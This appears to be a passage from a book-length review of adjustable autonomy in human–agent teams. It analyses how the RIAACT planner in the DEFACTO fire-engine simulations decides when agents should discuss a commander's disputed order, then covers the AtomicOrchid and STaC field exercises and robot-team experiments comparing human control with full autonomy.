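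Time is difficult to handle because it can take infinitely many values. The usual solution is to divide time into short intervals and treat every combination of state and interval as a separate state. The rover has only five states, but with a deadline four units away and intervals of a hundredth of a unit, it has 5 × 400 = 2,000 combined states. Longer intervals reduce this number but can miss the moment when the best action changes.

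Marecki and colleagues avoided the intervals by storing the value of each state as a formula that holds over a whole stretch of time. They approximated each action's length with a chain of exponential stages. An exponential stage is equally likely to finish in the next second no matter how long it has already lasted, which makes the integrals easy to calculate. For instance, three stages stand in for an action whose length is normally distributed with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. When all the rover's trips had exponential lengths, the method found a policy within 1 percent of the best in 2 milliseconds, compared with 1,000 milliseconds for the leading alternative.

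RIAACT uses this solver, but it may not have needed to, because a single team decision has only seven states. Dividing the 20 seconds that the published policies cover into hundredths of a second would turn these into 14,000 states. On a late-1990s computer, Boyan and Littman solved a telescope-scheduling problem of about that size in 1.3 seconds with intervals and 0.1 seconds without them. On their smallest problem, the commute, using intervals was faster. A second is a long time if the team has to plan during the emergency, and a large team makes many decisions, but a team could calculate its policy in advance.

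### Seven states and five actions

In RIAACT, a decision begins with whoever holds it and ends when the team has carried it out. The table gives the 2009 rewards, which are buildings saved out of ten. "Agreed" and "disputed" stand for the researchers' terms "consistent" and "inconsistent".

| State | Situation | Possible actions | Reward if carried out in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent has autonomy | The agent team holds the decision | Decide, transfer | – |
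| Human has autonomy | The commander holds the decision | Decide, transfer | – |
| Agreed agent decision | The agents have decided and the commander agrees | Execute | 6 |
| Disputed agent decision | The agents have decided and the commander disagrees | Resolve, execute | 5 |
| Agreed human decision | The commander has decided and the agents raise no objection | Execute | 10 |
| Disputed human decision | The commander has decided and the agents expect a substantial loss | Resolve, execute | 7.5 |
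| Finish | The team has carried out the decision | None | – |

*Transfer* passes the decision to the other side. *Decide* produces a choice, which the other side may dispute. *Resolve* is an attempt to reach agreement on a disputed decision, and *execute* puts the decision into effect. The 2009 version added *interrupt*, which stops an action before it is complete.

A human decision counts as agreed even when the agents know too little to dispute it. An order that sends an engine somewhere no agent can see would therefore earn the full 10, although it might be a mistake.

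Schurr and colleagues intended RIAACT to work with any method of resolving a disagreement, so they did not specify what the agent and the commander say to each other. The agent might show the commander what it can see, or the commander might explain the purpose of an order. The planner requires only an estimate of how long the discussion is likely to take.

The agents also have to avoid all arguing with the commander at once. An agent that calculates a policy sends it to the rest of the team. If any agent then detects a disagreement, the whole team commits to a single discussion, and any agent that learns the discussion has succeeded or become pointless tells the others. A commander with six engines therefore faces one objection to an order instead of six. Sharing a policy is also much faster than planning for every agent separately.

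### When a discussion is worth starting

For their 2008 policies, Schurr and colleagues gave each side a 50 percent chance of making a decision the other would accept. Transferring a decision took half a second on average, and deciding and executing took the agents the same average time. The commander took about three seconds to decide, with a standard deviation of one second.

With the 2009 rewards, the commander's decision is worth 8.75 on average and the agents' is worth 5.5, so the commander should decide whenever he has time. In the published policy, the agents hand him the decision if at least 3.9 seconds remain. If he already has it, he keeps it if more than 3.6 seconds remain and otherwise passes it to the agents, who decide faster and are more likely to meet the deadline.

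Under the 2005 strategies, a fire on the commander's list never returned to the agents. RIAACT solves this problem because it can return the fire to them when time is short, much like the H A_T strategy that the first experiments left out.

Once someone has made a decision and the other side disputes it, the choice is between executing it and discussing it. In the 2008 version, the team couldn't stop a discussion that had begun. If it overran the deadline, the team saved nothing. Let q be the probability that the discussion ends in time for the team to carry out the result. For a disputed human decision, talking is the better choice if

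q × 10 > 7.5

which means that q must be more than 75 percent. For a disputed agent decision, the condition is

q × 6 > 5

so q must be more than 83 percent. The team needs to be surer of finishing in the second case because it has less to gain. Agreement adds 2.5 buildings to a human decision but only one to an agent's.

Suppose the length of a discussion is normally distributed, with a mean of 9 seconds and a standard deviation of 5. The chance that the discussion has finished reaches 75 percent after 12.4 seconds and 83 percent after 13.8. Adding the roughly half a second the team needs to carry out the decision gives about 14.4 seconds for an agent's decision. Schurr and colleagues' program gave a threshold of 14.8 seconds, so this simple calculation accounts for nearly all of the threshold.

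The 2008 paper gives 6 as the reward for an agreed human decision, which is probably a misprint for 10. With a reward of 6, the agents' agreement would lower the value of the commander's order from 7.5 to 6, so discussing the order could never raise the expected reward. But the paper reports that discussing a disputed human decision does raise it when enough time remains. The threshold of 3.6 seconds also fits a reward of 10 better, because the commander and the agents would then be equally good choices at about 3.8 seconds, compared with about 4.5 seconds for a reward of 6.

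### Breaking off a discussion

The risk of missing the deadline is much smaller if the team can stop talking. Suppose ten seconds remain and the commander disputes an agent's decision, which is worth 5 as it stands. A discussion of the same type has a 58 percent chance of ending within ten seconds. Even if executing the result took no time, an uninterruptible discussion would be worth only

0.58 × 6 = 3.5

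so the agents should go ahead without the commander's agreement. If they can talk for seven seconds and then act on the disputed decision, the discussion has a 34 percent chance of success and its value rises to

0.34 × 6 + 0.66 × 5 = 5.3

The team should now talk, although the discussion will probably fail. Three seconds are almost always enough to carry out the original decision, so the team loses very little by trying.

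In the 2009 version, interruption lowered the threshold for discussing a disputed agent decision from 14.8 seconds before the deadline to 5.2. With less time left than that, the small chance of agreement doesn't justify the risk of being too late to act. Fewer than a quarter of discussions would end within 5.2 seconds, and the team can't spend all of that time talking.

Interruption could also restore the time limits on a person's decisions that 2002 strategies such as H(5)A already had. In the uninterruptible model, the planner chooses whether the commander should start deciding, and the agents must then wait for the decision. This resembles the rigid, one-shot transfers of control that Scerri and colleagues had criticized. Long waits were unlikely in the 2008 model because its commander rarely took more than five seconds, but a real commander might take longer, for example while answering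 the radio.

A RIAACT team that runs out of time to argue can still follow the commander's order, whereas an agent in the office system that gave up waiting for its user had to make the decision itself. Having the order is an advantage as long as following it is better than doing nothing, which the reward of 7.5 guarantees.

### Six engines and a simulated commander

Schurr and colleagues tested the planner in DEFACTO with six fire engines and a simulated human as incident commander. In every run, the commander had already given an order and the agents had objected to it. The team had 8.7 seconds before the fires would spread to neighbouring buildings and become uncontrollable.

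The researchers compared three policies: always accepting the disputed order, always rejecting it, and using RIAACT to calculate whether to discuss it or execute it. They drew the length of each discussion from one of five normal distributions and averaged the buildings saved over 50 runs. The next table shows each distribution and the share of discussions that would end within 8.7 seconds. These shares are calculated from the distributions and exclude the time needed to carry out the result.

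| Mean length (seconds) | Standard deviation (seconds) | Discussions that end within 8.7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | Nearly all |
| 6 | 4 | 75% |
| 9 | 5 | 48% |
| 12 | 6 | 29% |
| 12 | 2 | 5% |

In the 2008 test, the agents' objection was useful half the time. RIAACT saved more buildings than either fixed policy, but its advantage shrank as discussions grew longer. The advantage was smallest when discussions averaged 12 seconds with a standard deviation of 2, though the reported difference was still statistically significant (p = 0.016).

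That last result is hard to reconcile with the model. In the model, a team that can't interrupt a discussion should argue about a human order only if it has at least a 75 percent chance of finishing. Only the shortest discussions clearly meet this condition. With the three longest distributions, RIAACT should have executed the order at once and, apart from chance, scored the same as always accepting it. Perhaps the simulation let a team fall back on the order when time ran out. That would explain some benefit from discussions that average 9 seconds, but hardly any from the last distribution, in which about one discussion in 1,000 ends within six seconds. Schurr and colleagues do not say which fixed policy they compared RIAACT with in the significance test. If it was always rejecting, the result fits the model but doesn't show whether arguing was better than accepting.

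The 2009 version tested objections that were useful with probability 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. In at least one case at 0.3, RIAACT did worse than always accepting the order.

A probability of 0.3 is a harder test, as an example with invented payoffs shows. Suppose the team saves ten buildings if it correctly accepts or rejects an order, and five if it chooses wrongly.

| Chance that the objection is useful | Always accept | Always reject |
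|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.7 | 6.5 | 8.5 |

At a probability of 0.5, accepting is worth 7.5, the same as the published reward for a disputed human decision. Neither fixed policy is better than tossing a coin, so a discussion that always finds the right answer can add 2.5 buildings. At 0.3, it can add only 1.5 to what the team would get by accepting. The 2008 test therefore used the probability at which a discussion can help most, at least if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful.

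If RIAACT keeps valuing the disputed order at 7.5 when the order is really worth 8.5, it will argue too readily. In this example, the team should begin an uninterruptible discussion only if it has at least an 85 percent chance of finishing in time, but the planner would begin one at 75 percent. The planner also gives full reward to any result before the deadline. In the simulator, fires grow during the discussion, so more buildings can burn even if it ends in time or the team breaks it off. Either mistake could mean that accepting the order is the better policy at 0.3.

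At 0.7, always rejecting the disputed order should be the strongest fixed policy, since the objection is right more often than the order. But RIAACT has no action for rejecting an order. It can only try to change the commander's mind or carry out the order, and when there is no time to talk, it has to carry out the order. This leaves the final decision with the commander, for reasons that also apply to the substation, but it puts RIAACT at a disadvantage in a test scored only on buildings.

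### What the planner assumes

The researchers ran each setting 50 times, so chance affects the comparison far less than it affected the 2005 averages of three runs. They could run it that often because they simulated the human, but this means that no person took part. They also set how long the discussions lasted and how often the objections were useful. The experiment can therefore show how well a team does if agents are right in 30, 50 or 70 percent of disputes, but not how often they are right.

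For the same reason, it can't confirm that better local information explains the 2005 results. The simulated commander's bad orders were not caused by his lack of a view of the street. To test the explanation, researchers could let volunteers command the engines, record every order the agents objected to, and run the simulation twice from that point, once following the order and once following the agents' choice. If the agents' choice usually saved more buildings, the agents would have known something useful. Researchers could then show other volunteers what the agents could see, to find out whether the missing information was the cause.

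The rewards are also set so that human decisions always score higher than agent decisions, though the 2005 experiments had called the superiority of human decisions into question. Even a disputed human decision is worth 7.5, while an agreed agent decision is worth only 6, so with enough time the planner will always give the decision to the commander, whatever the size of the team. Yet with ten engines, the autonomous team had beaten two of the three volunteers under every strategy. The planner can't reproduce this result with the published rewards, so the experiments with it do not show how it would perform where human involvement had been most harmful.

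This limitation comes from the numbers more than the method. If an agreed human decision were worth 6 and a disputed one 4, the commander's decisions would average 5, less than the agents' 5.5. The planner would then leave the decision with the agents even with plenty of time. A team could use one set of rewards for four engines and another for ten, but someone would have to measure them first. The team formulas had the same problem with EQ_H, though RIAACT needs four values instead of two.

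Another assumption is that every discussion ends in agreement if it lasts long enough, and that agreement always raises the value of the decision. A commander and an agent that disagree about whether to save four houses or a substation may still disagree after they have exchanged everything they know. Or the commander may give in to an agent that is wrong. If a completed discussion produces agreement only with probability r, and otherwise leaves the order in dispute, an uninterruptible discussion of a human order pays only if

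q × (7.5 + 2.5 × r) > 7.5

With r at 1, the team needs the original 75 percent chance of finishing in time. With r at 0.5, it needs an 86 percent chance, which requires 14.3 seconds instead of 12.4, not counting execution time. If r is close to zero, talking is almost never worthwhile unless the team can interrupt it.

RIAACT also plans each decision separately, so it counts a nine-second discussion against the time available for that decision but not against the commander's other work. At volunteer 2's estimated pace of one order every 22.5 seconds, a commander would spend a fifth of the run arguing if the agents objected to half of the orders and each discussion lasted nine seconds. Meanwhile, the fires waiting on the list would grow. A planner that accounted for this lost time would have the agents argue less often, and probably only about orders with a lot at stake.

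The discussion lengths are also guesses. Three seconds is barely enough to read a short message and press a key. Persuading someone to change a plan may take much longer, and a commander may stop listening to the software's objections after repeated interruptions. Neither effect can appear with a simulated human whose discussions follow a fixed distribution.

Schurr later studied adjustable autonomy with people in a simulation of ground traffic at Dallas/Fort Worth International Airport, described in *A Testbed for Investigating Task Allocation Strategies between Air Traffic Controllers and Automated Agents* (Schurr, Good and colleagues, 2010). Two experienced controllers each completed four runs. In half of the runs, software continually adjusted which tasks went to the controller and which to an automated agent. In the others, it divided the tasks by a fixed rotation. Both controllers preferred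 the adjustable version, and one said that his mental workload rose substantially without it.

Their ratings showed no statistically significant differences. Effort and frustration tended to be lower with the adjustable version, but overall workload was slightly higher, at 55 against 49. The study compared two ways of sharing work with automation, so it had no fully autonomous baseline. It also did not use RIAACT. The researchers chose a scheduler that divides time into equal intervals because it made the constraints easier to write down and found the best schedule reasonably quickly. In their worked example, each interval lasted 15 seconds, longer than the whole time available for an argument in the DEFACTO test.

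## Field exercises in which software plans for human responders

DEFACTO's fire engines had no crews who could object, so they went wherever the latest decision sent them. Human responders can misunderstand, ignore or refuse an instruction. When people carry out the tasks, the team also can't run without them, so there is no fully autonomous baseline. Two projects tested planning software for such teams, with people moving around a real area in a simulated disaster. The software proposed who should do what, and people refused, changed or set limits on its plans.

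### A cloud on the phone and a street underfoot

Researchers at the universities of Southampton and Nottingham built AtomicOrchid, an outdoor game played with mobile phones. In its story, a satellite powered by radioactive fuel has crashed in a suburb. The players are first responders who have to bring casualties, food, medicine and fuel to safety before a radioactive cloud covers the area. The software simulates the cloud, and the players cover the real distances on foot. The researchers consulted emergency organisations, including the charity Rescue Global and Hampshire County Council, about the decisions players should have to make.

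Each player is a medic, soldier, firefighter or transporter, and each job needs two players with particular roles. At headquarters, a planning agent assigns the jobs and sends instructions to the players' phones, and a human commander can see the plan and override it. Players can ask for a different job, for example because they are tired or would prefer another one.

The researchers wanted real people because a simulated responder usually understands every message and follows every instruction. Earlier studies had found that planning technology in the field often added to responders' mental load and disrupted their work, which such a simulation would not show. The game also produces some physical strain and time pressure, but nobody is in danger, so players may refuse jobs more or less often than they would in a real emergency.

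The planner uses a multi-agent Markov decision process, which extends the kind of model used in RIAACT, the planner for discussing disputed orders. An action in this model combines one action per responder, so the number of possible actions grows exponentially with the size of the team. If eight responders each had five possible actions, the planner would have 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations to consider for a single step.

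AtomicOrchid has far too many combinations of positions, unfinished jobs and radiation levels for its planner to calculate a complete policy in advance. The planner therefore searches only for the best action in the current situation and plans again as the situation changes. It uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations, concentrating on the promising ones. The resulting plan is approximate but ready in time to use.

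The planner works on two levels. It assigns players to jobs, and it finds each player a route that avoids serious exposure to radiation. The two are connected, because a medic who is close to a casualty may have to walk a long way round the cloud. A pair can also start only when both members have arrived:

starting time = the longer of the two travel times

Suppose a medic is two minutes from a casualty and the nearest available soldier is six minutes away. The medic's short journey doesn't help, because the job can't start until the soldier arrives. It may be better to send that medic to a different job and pair the soldier with a medic who is farther away.

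### When a player refuses

In the field trials, flexible interaction between the players and the planning agent improved the team's performance, particularly when the agent responded quickly to requests for tasks. A player who has finished one job can then get another without waiting for a busy commander. The result is therefore mainly about delay, one of the four ways in which human decisions can make a team lose buildings or, in these trials, complete fewer tasks.

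Refusals can also correct the plan. Suppose the planner calculates that a medic and a soldier will reach a casualty in five minutes, and that the next-best pair would take seven. The medic comes to a locked gate that is not on the map, and going around it would make the journey 11 minutes. Refusing the job saves four minutes if the other pair has a clear route. But if the gate is open and the medic just prefers another job, the refusal adds two minutes.

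The researchers also discussed how this flexibility could lead to poor performance if left unchecked. The need for pairs is one reason it might. If each player refuses with probability r, independently of the other, the chance that both accept is (1 − r)², so the average number of proposals needed to fill a job is

1 ÷ (1 − r)²

On average, a pair needs about 1.6 proposals to accept one when players refuse a fifth of the proposals, and 2.8 when they refuse two fifths. If each proposal takes 30 seconds to read and answer, the average time before a pair accepts rises from 47 seconds to 83, while the cloud keeps spreading.

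A refusal can also disrupt other people's work. The replacement medic may already be halfway to a different job, where another soldier is waiting. If the planner reassigns the medic, it has to find that soldier a new partner or a new job. Players might also keep refusing the same unpleasant task, such as carrying a heavy crate from the far side of the area, until the cloud reaches the crate and the team loses it. This could happen even if each refusal was reasonable for the person who made it.

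How the planner should change the plan depends on why the player refused. If a medic refuses because a gate is locked and the planner only rules out that pairing, it may send the next pair to the same gate. If the medic reports the gate, the planner can correct the route for everyone. If the medic refuses because of tiredness, a rested medic could still take the same route. One possible safeguard would be to let players refuse at any time but ask for a brief reason, and to have the commander review any job that several pairs have refused.

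A responder who refuses an assignment has local information that the volunteers in the 2005 experiments lacked when they gave added orders from a flat map. The medic at the gate, for example, is correcting a plan made at headquarters. A refusal also restricts the planner less than a commander's order to do a particular job, because it rules out only one assignment and leaves the planner free to choose among the others.

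Not every refusal is useful, though. The medic knows about the gate but may not know that a soldier is waiting on the other side. Software agents that refuse orders have the same problem. But unlike a simulated engine, a person could get hurt, and so has another reason to refuse.

In AtomicOrchid, the commander could override the plan and the players could refuse it, so the total number of completed tasks combines the effects of both. To separate these effects, researchers could record the plan before each override or refusal and simulate what would have happened if everyone had followed it. They could also remove the commander and have the planner send its plans directly to the players, which would be the closest possible equivalent to the autonomous fire engines, since the game needs human players.

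### Repairs and rescues in Rome, New York

The other project also had a commander, but people contributed to the plan mainly before the exercise began. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid for a series of exercises in its Coordinators programme. In *Enabling Flexible Human Strategic Guidance for Multi-Agent Planning and Scheduling*, Maheswaran, Rogers and colleagues describe two exercises in the city of Rome, New York, and three in a park in Herndon, Virginia. Independent evaluators chose the scenarios and ran the exercises.

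Each team had eight people in the field and two commanders at a base. Three of the field members were specialists in gas, power and water repairs, and one was a medical specialist. The other four surveyed the sites and had various skills for minor repairs. The team earned points by repairing damaged services and by getting each injured person to a hospital or a working clinic before that person's deadline. There wasn't enough time to do all the work, so somebody had to decide what to leave undone.

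The rules made the responders depend on one another. Nobody could survey a site until someone with the right skills had turned off its gas and power. Some repairs needed two people at once, sometimes in different places. A clinic could take patients only after the team had repaired all the substations at its site and the main stations that supplied them. People could also get hurt or lose the use of their vehicles during the exercise.

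A day before the exercise, the teams received a map, the points for each kind of repair and rescue, and a range for the number of injured people at each site. They had to visit the sites to find out the details. *Human-Guided Real-Time Multi-Agent Coordination in Dynamic Uncertain Domains*, by Maheswaran, Rogers and colleagues, contrasts these conditions with the DEFACTO tests, which had assumed reliable communications and unlimited bandwidth. In the field, the radios were noisy, and often only the person at the site could see what had happened.

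The evaluators compared a team that had only radios with one that also had tablet computers running the planning software. Both teams had commanders, so the comparison measured what the software added to a human team. DEFACTO's baseline had instead measured what a commander added to a team of software agents.

### Strategy beforehand, assignments on the day

The radio team already divided its decisions between headquarters and the field. Maheswaran, Szekely and Sanchez, in *Automated Adaptation of Strategic Guidance in Multiagent Coordination*, explain that its commanders realised they could not make every detailed decision. They set up small groups and gave each group a route and certain kinds of work it was allowed to do. During the exercise, one commander worked out the situation from the radio reports, and the other sent people to the sites, where they decided for themselves how to do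 the work.

This still left the commanders with a lot to remember. In one example, a responder reports a power fault and the commander sends the power specialist, but the responder then fixes the fault alone. The specialist will make an unnecessary trip unless the commander remembers to redirect them. Commanders could take a few minutes to gather reports, choose the next assignments and pass them on, work that software could do in seconds.

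The researchers called their method STaC, for subteams, tasks and constraints. Before the exercise, people write a strategy specifying which responders form a group, which tasks they should take on and in what order, and what limits apply. For instance, two responders might repair gas supplies at sites A and B while two others repair power at C and D. They then regroup to rescue injured people, moving on after six rescues. A time limit can switch a group from repairs to rescues when the exercise is nearly over.

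The strategy does not include the broken transformer or the person with a head injury, because nobody has found them yet. Once the responders report what they find, the software assigns people to specific repairs and rescues. It adds up the skills that the current task still needs, keeps the smallest group that can supply them, and sends everyone else to the next task in the strategy. If one of two responders can do all the gas repairs at site A, the other can go to site B.

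When several groups of the same size would do, the software tries to release the people with the rarest skills. The value of a skill is

1 ÷ number of people who have it

and a person's value is the sum over that person's skills. If four people can do minor gas repairs, that skill is worth 0.25. A specialist who is also the only one able to do major gas repairs is worth 1.25. For a minor repair, the software keeps someone worth 0.25 and frees the specialist. It looks only at the current task, however, so it may hold on to someone whose skills will be essential at the next one.

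People had to supply the strategy because the planning programs of the time could not. Maheswaran and colleagues tested several on simplified versions of the problem, without uncertainty or deadlines. Only two programs solved any of these, and neither could handle more than five sites. The Herndon scenarios had 15 sites and more than 100 repairs and rescues, which needed over 400 actions.

During the exercises, the software gave the commanders a full picture of events but did not let them revise its strategy. Maheswaran and colleagues left that feature for future work, and argued that a person who planned during these exercises would have become a bottleneck. People made the strategic decisions before the exercises began, so those decisions could not delay the responders or interrupt a job, as a new order might. But the strategy could rest on an assumption that turned out to be wrong, such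 as which clinic would be worth repairing.

### A loss in Rome and three wins in Herndon

In Rome, the team with the software lost to the radio team in two of three scenarios. The strategy language was much simpler then. It treated all responders as one group and could not limit which of their skills they used at a site. Maheswaran and colleagues saw that the radio team carried out its strategies less efficiently than the software but could use far more sophisticated ones. They then designed the richer language, partly by studying what the radio team had done.

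In Herndon, the team with the software won all three 90-minute exercises, scoring 26, 26 and 24 percent more than the radio team. All the teams had a week of training, including three days of full practice scenarios, and a retired US Marines commander coached the radio team.

A third team in Herndon used different planning software and scored below the radio team every time, so giving responders a planning program was not enough by itself. *Distributed Scheduling Agents for Disaster Response* (Barbulescu, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) similarly reports that its scheduling agents' performance in a field exercise with repairs and casualties depended heavily on strong strategic guidance at the start.

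The improvement from Rome to Herndon fits this explanation, but besides the richer language, the Herndon exercises had a different area, different scenarios and more experienced developers. The three wins in Herndon were all by one team over another, so they could also partly reflect the people on the teams. If the teams had been equally good, the one with the software would have won all three by chance one time in eight, although three such similar leads make luck less likely.

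The researchers used simulations to find out which parts of the software mattered. They kept the strategy and the method of moving people between tasks, but replaced the programs that planned individual repairs and rescues with very simple ones. The simple programs chose repairs at random. For rescues, they picked the injured person with the earliest deadline who could still reach a medical facility alive, and never had a responder wait for a partner. The full software scored 5.8, 8.4 and 24.8 percent higher than the simplified version.

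Together, these figures and the field results give a rough breakdown of the lead. In the table, the radio team's score is 100 in each exercise, and the middle row is an estimate.

| | Exercise 1 | Exercise 2 | Exercise 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio team | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| STaC strategy with simple task planners (estimate) | 119 | 116 | 99 |
| STaC team | 126 | 126 | 124 |

Without good planning at the individual sites, most of the lead would have remained in the first two exercises, but almost none would have remained in the third, which emphasised rescues. Critically injured people were worth more points but usually needed two responders to load them, so a program that never waited for a partner left many of the most valuable rescues until too late.

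### Whether the human strategies helped

A clever strategy could have won the exercises even if the software added little. To check, Maheswaran and colleagues simulated nine simple strategies, each of which repaired zero, one or two clinics and split the responders into one, two or four groups. The groups took turns choosing the most valuable remaining site, then did every task there, whether or not it was worth the time.

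In the first two exercises, the strategies that repaired at least one clinic beat the radio team's real score in 11 of 12 comparisons. Judging by informal conversations with its members, the radio team had probably used more sophisticated strategies, so its difficulty seems to have been in carrying them out. Its commanders often received several calls at once and put some callers on hold, and they sometimes sent people to sites that didn't need them. The researchers did not measure how many points the team lost to delay and how many to limited attention.

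The same simulations are the closest this project came to a test without human judgement, because people chose only the number of clinics and groups and a fixed rule did the rest. The strategies that people had designed for the field exercises scored higher than all nine rule-based strategies in every exercise. The execution software was the same for both, so human decisions improved the result. In 2005, by contrast, human decisions made the result worse for two of the three volunteers with ten fire engines.

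The difference in timing may explain much of this. Unlike the DEFACTO volunteers, the strategists in Herndon had a day to prepare and could test their ideas in simulations that took 20 minutes each. They decided which work was worth doing, such as repairing a clinic early to shorten the journeys for later rescues, and left the software to react to events.

A field trial would give stronger evidence for this. The simulations came within 4 percent of the real scores for the strategies the team had used, but simulated responders follow their assignments. If people in the field refused or misunderstood complicated strategies more often than simple ones, the simulations would overstate the advantage of the complicated ones.

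*Decision-Support for Real-Time Multi-Agent Coordination*, by Maheswaran, Rogers and colleagues, describes a shorter version of the exercise, demonstrated on laptops, in which participants carried out the same strategy with and without the software. With enough participants, this comparison could help separate the value of the software's assignments from the value of the strategy, because both groups would start with the same human plan.

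It would not show what happens when a commander intervenes halfway through. Maheswaran and colleagues suggested combining STaC with DEFACTO's approach, so that the software would ask people about an assignment when the decision was critical and they had time to consider it. To test this, evaluators could give two teams the same strategy and software and let only one commander change assignments during the exercise. They would also need to record what the responders knew at the time, since a commander's change might send someone back to the locked gate.

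## Whether the result repeats in robot, vehicle and language-model teams

Robots and unmanned vehicles can work without people, so researchers can test whether a team of them does better or worse when a person intervenes more, as the 2005 experiments did with simulated fire engines. Groups at Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Pittsburgh and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published such experiments between 2006 and 2012. A person usually improved the result. But in the comparisons most similar to the 2005 experiments, the teams had only three or four members, and the 2005 volunteers had also generally helped when there were four fire engines.

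### One robot or several

Research on single robots gives little reason to expect a person to do harm. Wang and Lewis, in *Mixed-initiative multirobot control in USAR*, cite studies in which sharing control between a person and one robot worked better than either full autonomy or steering by remote control. (USAR stands for urban search and rescue.)

Sellner, Heger and colleagues explained in *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly* (2006) why sharing control of a robot team is harder than sharing control of one robot. An operator can watch a single robot all the time and see when it gets into trouble, but will miss things when in charge of several, so the robots need a way to ask for help. The operator then has to work out what has happened to a robot that he may not have looked at for minutes, and the other robots have to stay coordinated with the one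 he is controlling.

An operator also has less time for each robot as the team grows. Suppose each robot needs 15 seconds of attention a minute. Four robots take up all of the operator's time, and a fifth creates a queue. A robot in the queue delays only its own work if the robots work independently, but it may hold up the others if they depend on one another. A person whose judgement improves the work of one robot may therefore still slow down a team.

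### Three robots building a frame

Sellner and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon used three real robots to build a square frame from four beams and four connectors. One robot carried the cameras, a crane held each connector still, and the third robot pushed the beams into place. NASA paid for the work, which was aimed at building large structures in orbit.

They compared four ways of dividing control, using "sliding autonomy" as their name for adjustable autonomy:

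- full autonomy, with no operator;
- help on request, in which the robots could call the operator but he could not interrupt them;
- open intervention, in which he could also take over whenever he wanted;
- direct control, in which he steered all the robots himself.

Each run consisted of fitting one beam, which completed one side of the square. The robots did 24 runs alone. Two operators each did 48 runs in random order, with 12 under direct control, 16 with help on request and 20 with open intervention. Both operators were project members. The researchers had wanted to use outsiders, but after 14 hours of training the novices still took three times as long as the experts.

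Without an operator, the robots completed 75 percent of the sides, in an average of 7.3 minutes each. Under direct control, they completed 96 percent, but the operators' average times were between 12 and 15 minutes. The two shared arrangements took about as long as full autonomy. Their success rates were generally between those of full autonomy and direct control and rose with the operator's involvement, although one operator did no better than the robots alone when he could only answer requests.

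The difference in reliability matters more for the whole frame than for one side. If failures on the four sides were independent, the robots alone would complete a square frame 32 percent of the time (0.75⁴), compared with 85 percent under direct control. But with only 24 runs per method, the rates correspond to 18 successes for the robots alone and 23 under direct control. If the two methods were equally reliable, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

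Whether direct control is worth the extra time depends on how much damage a failure does. The reported times leave out failed runs. If the robots could restart a failed side, and a failed attempt took as long as a successful one, full autonomy would still be faster, at about 9.7 minutes per finished side compared with at least 12.7 for direct control. But if a failure in orbit destroyed a beam, direct control would probably be better. The choice is harder in a fire, because a slow decision can itself cause the loss of a building.

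In a workload questionnaire, the operators rated direct control as roughly twice as demanding as the shared arrangements. Help on request was not always the easiest of these. One operator found it frustrating, perhaps because the robots' requests kept interrupting his other task.

### Deciding when to call the operator

The robots did not follow a fixed rule such as asking after two failures. Their software compared the expected time to finish a task if the operator made the next attempt with the expected time if the robots did. For the robots, with a probability p of success, this is

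p × time if they succeed + (1 − p) × (time lost in failing + expected time afterwards)

The software estimated these values from earlier attempts, and kept a separate record for each operator. In an invented example, the robots take 40 seconds to insert a beam successfully and lose 90 seconds if they fail. The operator always succeeds in 80 seconds. If p is 0.6 and the operator takes over after a failure, letting the robots try first takes

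0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × (90 + 80) = 92 seconds

so they should ask for help at once. If p is 0.8, the average falls to 66 seconds and they should try first.

Sellner and colleagues acknowledged that the method ignored the operator's other work, so the software could ask one person for help with several tasks at once. In the example with p at 0.6, suppose the operator needs another 30 seconds on another task. Asking him now takes 110 seconds, while letting the robots try still takes 92, because he will be free by the time they fail. Letting the robots try is now the better choice, although neither they nor the operator have become any better at the task. DEFACTO's fires could pile up on the commander's list for the same reason. Sellner and colleagues suggested adding the expected wait to the calculation, which would also suit fire engines.

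An operator returning to the robots also needs time to see what is wrong. In a second experiment, 32 people played a video game, then watched recordings of failed attempts to insert a beam and said which of seven problems had made the robots ask for help. They answered fastest when shown five to ten seconds of video from the camera robot and a simple drawing of the beam and connector. Longer recordings and more camera views tended to make answers more accurate but slower, so a display that improves a commander's decisions may also delay them.

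Sellner and colleagues' results contradict any general claim that human intervention makes a team worse, but they support the concern about delay. They show less about task conflicts, because the robots worked in a fixed order and the operator usually completed the step they were already on. The team could lose its coordination if he did something else first or undid earlier work, a problem the researchers left for later.

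### Looking for victims with three robots

Wang and Lewis ran a study more like the fire-engine experiments. Their study ran on Machinetta, the same coordination software that DEFACTO used, and they discussed the 2005 result. The 14 paid participants came from the University of Pittsburgh community and had never controlled robots before. They directed three simulated robots through a damaged building and had 20 minutes to find up to 14 victims and mark them on a map.

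Each participant searched one building under manual control and another under mixed control, and the order varied between participants. Under manual control, the robots moved only when the operator told them to. Under mixed control, they explored by themselves and avoided searching the same places, but the operator could redirect any of them. As a baseline, the researchers ran the robots without an operator 16 times in each building.

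| Comparison | Area explored | Victims found |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed control and full autonomy | No clear difference (p = 0.58) | More with mixed control (p < 0.001) |
| Manual control and full autonomy | More with full autonomy (p < 0.001) | More with manual control (p < 0.001) |
| Mixed and manual control | More with mixed control (p < 0.004) | Perhaps more with mixed control (p = 0.088) |

The median for the robots alone was five victims. Participants' medians, with both kinds of control combined, were seven in one building and eight in the other.

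The last comparison looks stronger in *Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue*, an earlier report by Wang, Lewis and Scerri of what appears to be the same experiment. They gave a p-value of 0.044, below the usual limit of 0.05, but they used a test that looks for a difference only in the expected direction. The later test allowed for a difference in either direction. This comparison concerns the value of the robots' cooperation, while the two comparisons with full autonomy concern the value of the person.

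Participants helped in finding victims, but they did not clearly increase the area that cooperating robots explored, and they reduced it when they had to plan every route themselves. The exploration result agrees with the 2005 results for ten fire engines, since deciding where to explore is the part of the job most like assigning engines to fires.

That advantage depends partly on how the researchers scored the robots. The software could not recognise people, so Wang and Lewis counted a victim as found if the body was on camera for at least two seconds and filled at least a ninth of the small video picture. A stricter rule would have made the participants look more useful. The rule also credited the robots with recognising every victim who met it, although real robots with that software would have needed a person to recognise any of them.

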